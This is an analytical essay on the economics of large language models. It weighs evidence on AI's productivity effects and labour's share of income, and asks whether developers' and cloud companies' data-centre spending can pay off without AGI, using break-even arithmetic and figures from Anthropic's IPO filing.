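Companies describe their own results much more favorably. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls. Goldman Sachs compiled corporate anecdotes of this kind and found an average boost of 32%. Keynes compares this to estimating children's talents from what their parents say at the playground. Executives choose which projects to mention to investors and rarely include failures.

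*For big companies seeking ROI from AI, people matter more than models* (Kahn, 2026) cites figures from ServiceNow, which sells AI software to businesses and so has its own reasons for optimism. Among the companies that scored in the top fifth of ServiceNow's index of AI maturity, 57% were investing in training staff to use AI, compared with 4% of the rest. Training probably helps, but if companies score higher on the index for training their staff, the difference is partly a result of how the index is calculated.

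### Output per hour and labour's share

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of annual growth over the past two years. That growth is respectable but doesn't look like a boom.

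A small effect would be impossible to detect in this number. If AI had raised productivity across the whole economy by 0.29% over three years, as the executives estimated for their own firms, it would have added about a tenth of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. An unusual harvest or a late data revision can move the statistics by more than that. The middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues would be easier to detect because it implies roughly two extra percentage points of growth a year through 2030.

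Early in 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice its average over the previous decade. He thought AI was already having an effect, and argued that the economy was moving into a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. It also objects that spending on data centres could account for much of the growth. Building and equipping data centres raises output before anyone uses them. Growth has been slower since his estimate, which doesn't support his argument but doesn't refute it either.

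In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. They attribute most of the recent improvement in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects later because AI, like electricity and computers before it, is spreading widely, improving quickly and prompting other inventions.

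Comparing industries gives a more positive picture. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked workers how much time AI saved them, then compared each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT's release with its trend from 2015 to 2019. Keynes reports that productivity had picked up most in the industries where workers said they saved the most time, such as information services. Comparing each industry with its own trend accounts for differences in long-run growth, but something else could also have raised productivity in the same industries at the same time.

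Labour's share of income has meanwhile fallen to a record low. International Business Times, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026), reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share can be written as

labour's share = pay per hour / income produced per hour

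with both measured in current dollars. If income per hour rises by 5% and pay by 4%, a share of 50% falls to about 49.5%. Workers can therefore be better off while their share shrinks.

Machines replacing workers would have this effect, but so would several other things. Chipmakers and their shareholders have earned enormous profits from the construction of data centres. Gross income also includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which grows when companies buy chips that last only a few years. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on employment have been small and mixed so far, so it is hard to attribute much of the fall to machines replacing workers. Building AI may explain more of the fall than using it does.

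### Why gains can arrive late

Brynjolfsson explains the delay with the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips before it rises. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units. It takes five of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI and train their colleagues. The firm now produces 95 units with the same 100 workers, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. It has also built a better way of working, but statisticians have no good way to count that as output.

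If the five then go back to production and the firm makes 110 units, productivity appears to jump by almost 16% in one year. The true improvement is 10% over two years. Official figures can therefore understate the benefits while firms are reorganising and overstate them afterwards.

Firms seem to need time. The company with the order to double output took ten months, and the Ramp study found no growth in staff for the first six to twelve months. The economist Robert Solow noticed a similar delay in 1987, when companies were investing rapidly in computers but productivity growth stayed slow. Growth picked up in the 1990s, but that doesn't show that every expensive new technology will eventually repay its users.

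### What GDP leaves out

Some benefits will never appear in these statistics. GDP mostly counts goods and services at the price people pay. If someone pays $20 a month for a language model but would have paid up to $100, GDP includes the $20 and misses the other $80, which economists call consumer surplus. A model can also reduce GDP while making people better off. If a tenant gets a good letter from a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300, spending falls by $300 even though the tenant still has the letter.

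The size of this hidden benefit is very uncertain. Researchers can ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and can make the question more serious by paying some of them to do it. METR would like to try this with its technical workers. Until someone does this with a representative group of users, large claims about consumer surplus rest on little more than the fact that many people use the models.

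GDP also leaves out harms. If AI lets applicants send ten times as many job applications, employers have to read them or buy software to do it, and GDP counts that software as extra output. If a student learns less because a model wrote the essay, this year's national accounts don't record the loss. GDP therefore misses both benefits and harms, although the time people save in private life is probably a large benefit.

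### When "too early to see" stops being an answer

The delay in productivity gains and the omission of some benefits from the measurements are both real, but they could be used to excuse any result. Someone who relies on them can treat a rise in productivity as the start of the gains, and explain the lack of a rise by saying that firms are still investing or that the benefits aren't measured. They should say in advance what result would count as disappointing.

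The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, and the American executives expect about 2.3%. A similar survey at the end of 2028 could test this forecast. If nine in ten firms still report no effect, even though their staff use AI for ten hours a week instead of one or two, it will be much harder to argue that the gains are merely delayed. If use is still light, the problem will be adoption, and the survey will provide less evidence about what the models can do.

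The answer should come sooner in software. By March 2026, 95% of the companies in the Harvard study had introduced coding agents. If companies take about a year to adapt, their teams should be finishing noticeably more features by mid-2027. If they are only producing more code and longer review queues, the weak links will look like a lasting limit on this kind of AI rather than a stage in its adoption.

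A study of chatbots from 2024 can't measure what agents do in 2026, and METR's two trials show how quickly a result can go out of date. But a defence of language models that always relies on the newest one, which nobody has had time to study, can't be proved wrong. Following the same firms through several generations of tools would show whether better models bring larger gains in finished work.

Sceptics can likewise protect their view by attributing every improvement to tariffs, layoffs or unusually good managers. More experiments like the one with the 515 start-ups would make both defences harder to maintain, because control firms face the same tariffs and have had just as long to adapt.

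## Whether the investment pays off if AGI does not arrive

If competition between developers keeps prices low, most of the value that LLMs create goes to customers. Developers have to pay for research, staff and new data centres out of what is left, so LLMs could be worth far more to their users than they cost to run and still lose money for the people who financed them.

### What developers earn and spend

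Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. That left 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after marketing and fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Computing for training, research and internal use cost at least another $5.9 billion.

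Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the cost of its chips between customers and research, so outsiders can't check the 85%. But its total computing bill was $8.95 billion, so revenue would have covered the cost of serving customers however the company divided the bill. Similarly, Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that the American AI industry had revenue of perhaps $100 billion in 2025, which was ample for running the models but not for developing new ones.

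The two leading developers had very different results from July to September 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026):

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
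| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares and charges for charitable donations. The company had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed its operating loss mainly on $2 billion of those charges and $5 billion of computing rented at short notice. The revenue figures are not fully comparable either. Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

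Some of the largest reported losses overstate how much cash AI companies are losing. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes about $94.3 billion of that to an accounting charge. Investors held notes that they could exchange for shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. Accountants record that increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company.

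Some of the encouraging revenue figures also call for caution. Companies often quote a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion that month, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

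The companies that build the data centres spend far more than this. NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026) puts capital spending by the four largest American cloud companies at around $730 billion in 2026 and $935 billion in 2027. In the September quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on construction and equipment than they generated in operating cash. Much of the money goes to Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion.

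### What a data centre has to earn

Suppose a company raises $100 billion for data centres and pays it back, with a return, in equal yearly amounts over the life of the chips. The yearly payment is

C = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where K is the outlay, r is the cost of capital (the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require), and n is the number of years the chips stay useful. If a share m of revenue is left after every other cost, from electricity to salaries, the company breaks even at a yearly revenue of C / m.

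Take a life of five years, which is the length of Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom, a cost of capital of 10%, and 60 cents left from each dollar. The payment is then $26.4 billion a year and the revenue needed is $44 billion. Nobody knows the right inputs, so it helps to vary them:

| Change to the example | Yearly payment | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $26.4 billion | $44 billion |
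| Chips last eight years | $18.7 billion | $31 billion |
| Chips last three years | $40.2 billion | $67 billion |
| Cost of capital is 18% | $32.0 billion | $53 billion |
| Only 40 cents left from each dollar | $26.4 billion | $66 billion |
| A third of the money buys buildings that last 20 years | $21.5 billion | $36 billion |
| Three years, 18% and 40 cents together | $46.0 billion | $115 billion |

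The revenue needed depends more on the life of the chips and the margin than on the cost of capital. An 18% cost of capital raises the revenue needed by only about a fifth, while chips that become obsolete after three years raise it by half. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports a yield close to 18% on bonds from CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI chips.

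The example also assumes steady revenue. If newer chips lower the price of the same amount of computing by 20% a year, first-year revenue has to be $63 billion instead of $44 billion, because revenue falls each year after that.

### What would have to be true without AGI

If every $100 billion of outlay requires $44 billion of revenue a year, the cloud companies' spending for 2026 requires $321 billion a year, or $732 billion with the spending for 2027 included. The latest revenue run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI total about $131 billion. The real gap is smaller because cloud companies also use their data centres for search, advertising and ordinary computing, but it is still large.

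Chatbot subscriptions can't close the gap between AI spending and revenue. OpenAI has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Even if all of its roughly 1.2 billion weekly users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $282 billion a year, less than the spending for 2026 alone requires. Most of the money would have to come from businesses that pay to have work done.

Sellers of AI would need $732 billion a year to break even on two years of building. In the lowest scenario for 2030 from Korinek and colleagues, the economy gains 1.6%, which is worth $480 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy, so American customers could not pay the full amount out of the gain. In their middle scenario, the gain is 8.3%, or about $2.5 trillion a year, and sellers could break even by keeping about 30% of it, or less with sales abroad. That would require a large change in office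 work, but it would not require AGI.

Continuing to build at that pace looks harder. If chips last five years, five years' worth of data centres would be in use at once. At $935 billion of spending a year, the companies would need about $2.1 trillion of revenue, or more than four-fifths of the gain in the middle scenario. So without AGI, or something close to it, they would probably have to build more slowly, use their chips for longer or find much cheaper ones.

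PIMCO, an investment manager, made a more pessimistic calculation with figures from 2025. It estimated that $200 billion of servers could serve 4.9 billion people, assuming that each server costs $350,000, produces 2,000 tokens a second and is busy half the time. If each person paid $20 a month, the total would be about $1.2 trillion a year. PIMCO concludes that investors must expect AI to create lucrative new products as well as save labour.

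But $1.2 trillion is what the servers could earn if they were fully booked at that price, not what they need to earn. In the example above, $200 billion of servers would break even at $88 billion a year. PIMCO also assumes each user uses only about 300,000 tokens a month. A busy coding agent can use that many quickly, so it could take far fewer people to fill the same servers.

Anthropic's contracts pose a smaller version of the problem. The company has promised to spend about $900.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, and it expects to spend $451.6 billion of that before the end of 2030, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). The spending through 2030 averages about $106 billion a year. If marketing and partner fees keep taking 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic needs about $131 billion of yearly revenue to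 cover it, before paying its researchers. This is about 60% above its October run rate, and its revenue grew by 47% in one quarter. Anthropic therefore needs more growth, but these contracts alone don't require it to invent AGI.

### Whether demand would survive a stall

The best evidence of lasting demand is how existing customers behave. Net revenue retention measures this by comparing a group of customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier. In June, PitchBook (2026) conservatively estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%. The company's filing puts it at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Anthropic also says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply.

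However, Claude improved a great deal during that year, so the figure doesn't show that spending would keep growing if the models stopped improving. Demand is also concentrated. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 billion each. Anthropic doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether they use Claude profitably or pay for it with investors' money. Many customers can cancel at any time, and if they did, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the computing it has committed to buy.

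Torsten Slok's figures on large companies' flat profit margins suggest little benefit from AI outside the technology sector. He argues that most of corporate America doesn't need the latest model and is "unwilling to pay for it", The Indian Express reports. If he is right, companies will use cheap models for routine work, and developers of the most expensive models will have to recover their costs from a small number of customers.

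Developers' plans also assume that the models will get much better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to grow from $4.6 billion in 2025 to more than $600 billion in 2030, according to a Financial Times report repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026). Goldman was the lead bank for the share sale, so it had an interest in a high forecast. Even so, it expects operating losses until 2029 and an operating profit of only about 11% of revenue in 2030.

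If progress stalled, a developer that no longer expected better models could save money by stopping most of its research. But its rivals could do the same, and customers would then be choosing between very similar products. Ilya Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that companies whose progress had stalled could still earn stupendous revenue, but perhaps not profits, because they would have to work hard to differentiate themselves. Gary Marcus has likewise long argued that developers have little to protect them from price wars.

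Prices are already falling. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. Anthropic says it kept its margins despite the lower prices of its September models, because the models had also become cheaper to run. Falling prices therefore don't prove that there is a ruinous price war, at least while costs fall as fast, but they do mean that customers receive more of the value.

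### Who would bear the losses

If a company builds data centres that fail, its shareholders lose money, and its lenders can too if it borrowed to build them. CoreWeave, for example, has about $50 billion of debt. The research firm Gartner warns that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be at risk of impairment by 2030, meaning that owners would have to record in their accounts that the assets are worth less than they paid for them.

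Suppliers also help finance their customers. Nvidia's stakes in private companies have risen to $47.9 billion, and it has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales before anyone has paid for a finished service. Such deals make sense if demand appears later, but the supplier loses both a customer and an investment if it doesn't.

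Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing, resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A sharp fall in one developer's spending would therefore reduce both the sales of several other companies and the value of their investments.

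Users could still benefit after such losses. If the owner of a new $100 billion data centre went bankrupt and sold it for $40 billion, the buyer would need about $18 billion of revenue a year instead of $44 billion, and could charge much less. Morningstar notes that 19th-century railways and dot-com-era information technology ruined investors but raised productivity for decades. The comparison is weaker for chips, which may be obsolete in five years, than for buildings and power connections. After a slump, computing might stay cheap for only a few years unless someone kept replacing the chips.

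### Why share prices don't settle the argument

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Six days later they fell as low as $73.85, a drop of about a third, without a comparable decline in Claude's capabilities. Between those dates, Levent Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

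A share price is an estimate of future profits, reduced by the return that investors require for waiting and taking risks. If a company will earn $10 a share next year and its profits will then grow by 5% a year forever, investors who require 9% will pay 10 / (0.09 − 0.05), or $250. If they start to require 10%, they will pay only $200, a fifth less, although the company sells as much as before.

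The brokerage JM Financial thinks something like this happened in November. Because earnings were still strong, it attributes the fall in AI shares to borrowing costs, political resistance to data centres and doubts about how companies were financing them. Chipmakers' strong earnings come partly from the same spending that investors doubt, so they don't show that the spending will pay off. The fall in share prices also doesn't show that LLMs are useless to their users.

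A boom is equally poor evidence that LLMs lead to AGI. Some people may have bought Anthropic's shares because they feared missing a rare opportunity, as one analyst told The Korea Times. Others may have expected large profits from ordinary office work. A company could be worth trillions without building AGI if its models handled half the world's paperwork. And a company that did build AGI might earn very little if five rivals had also built it.
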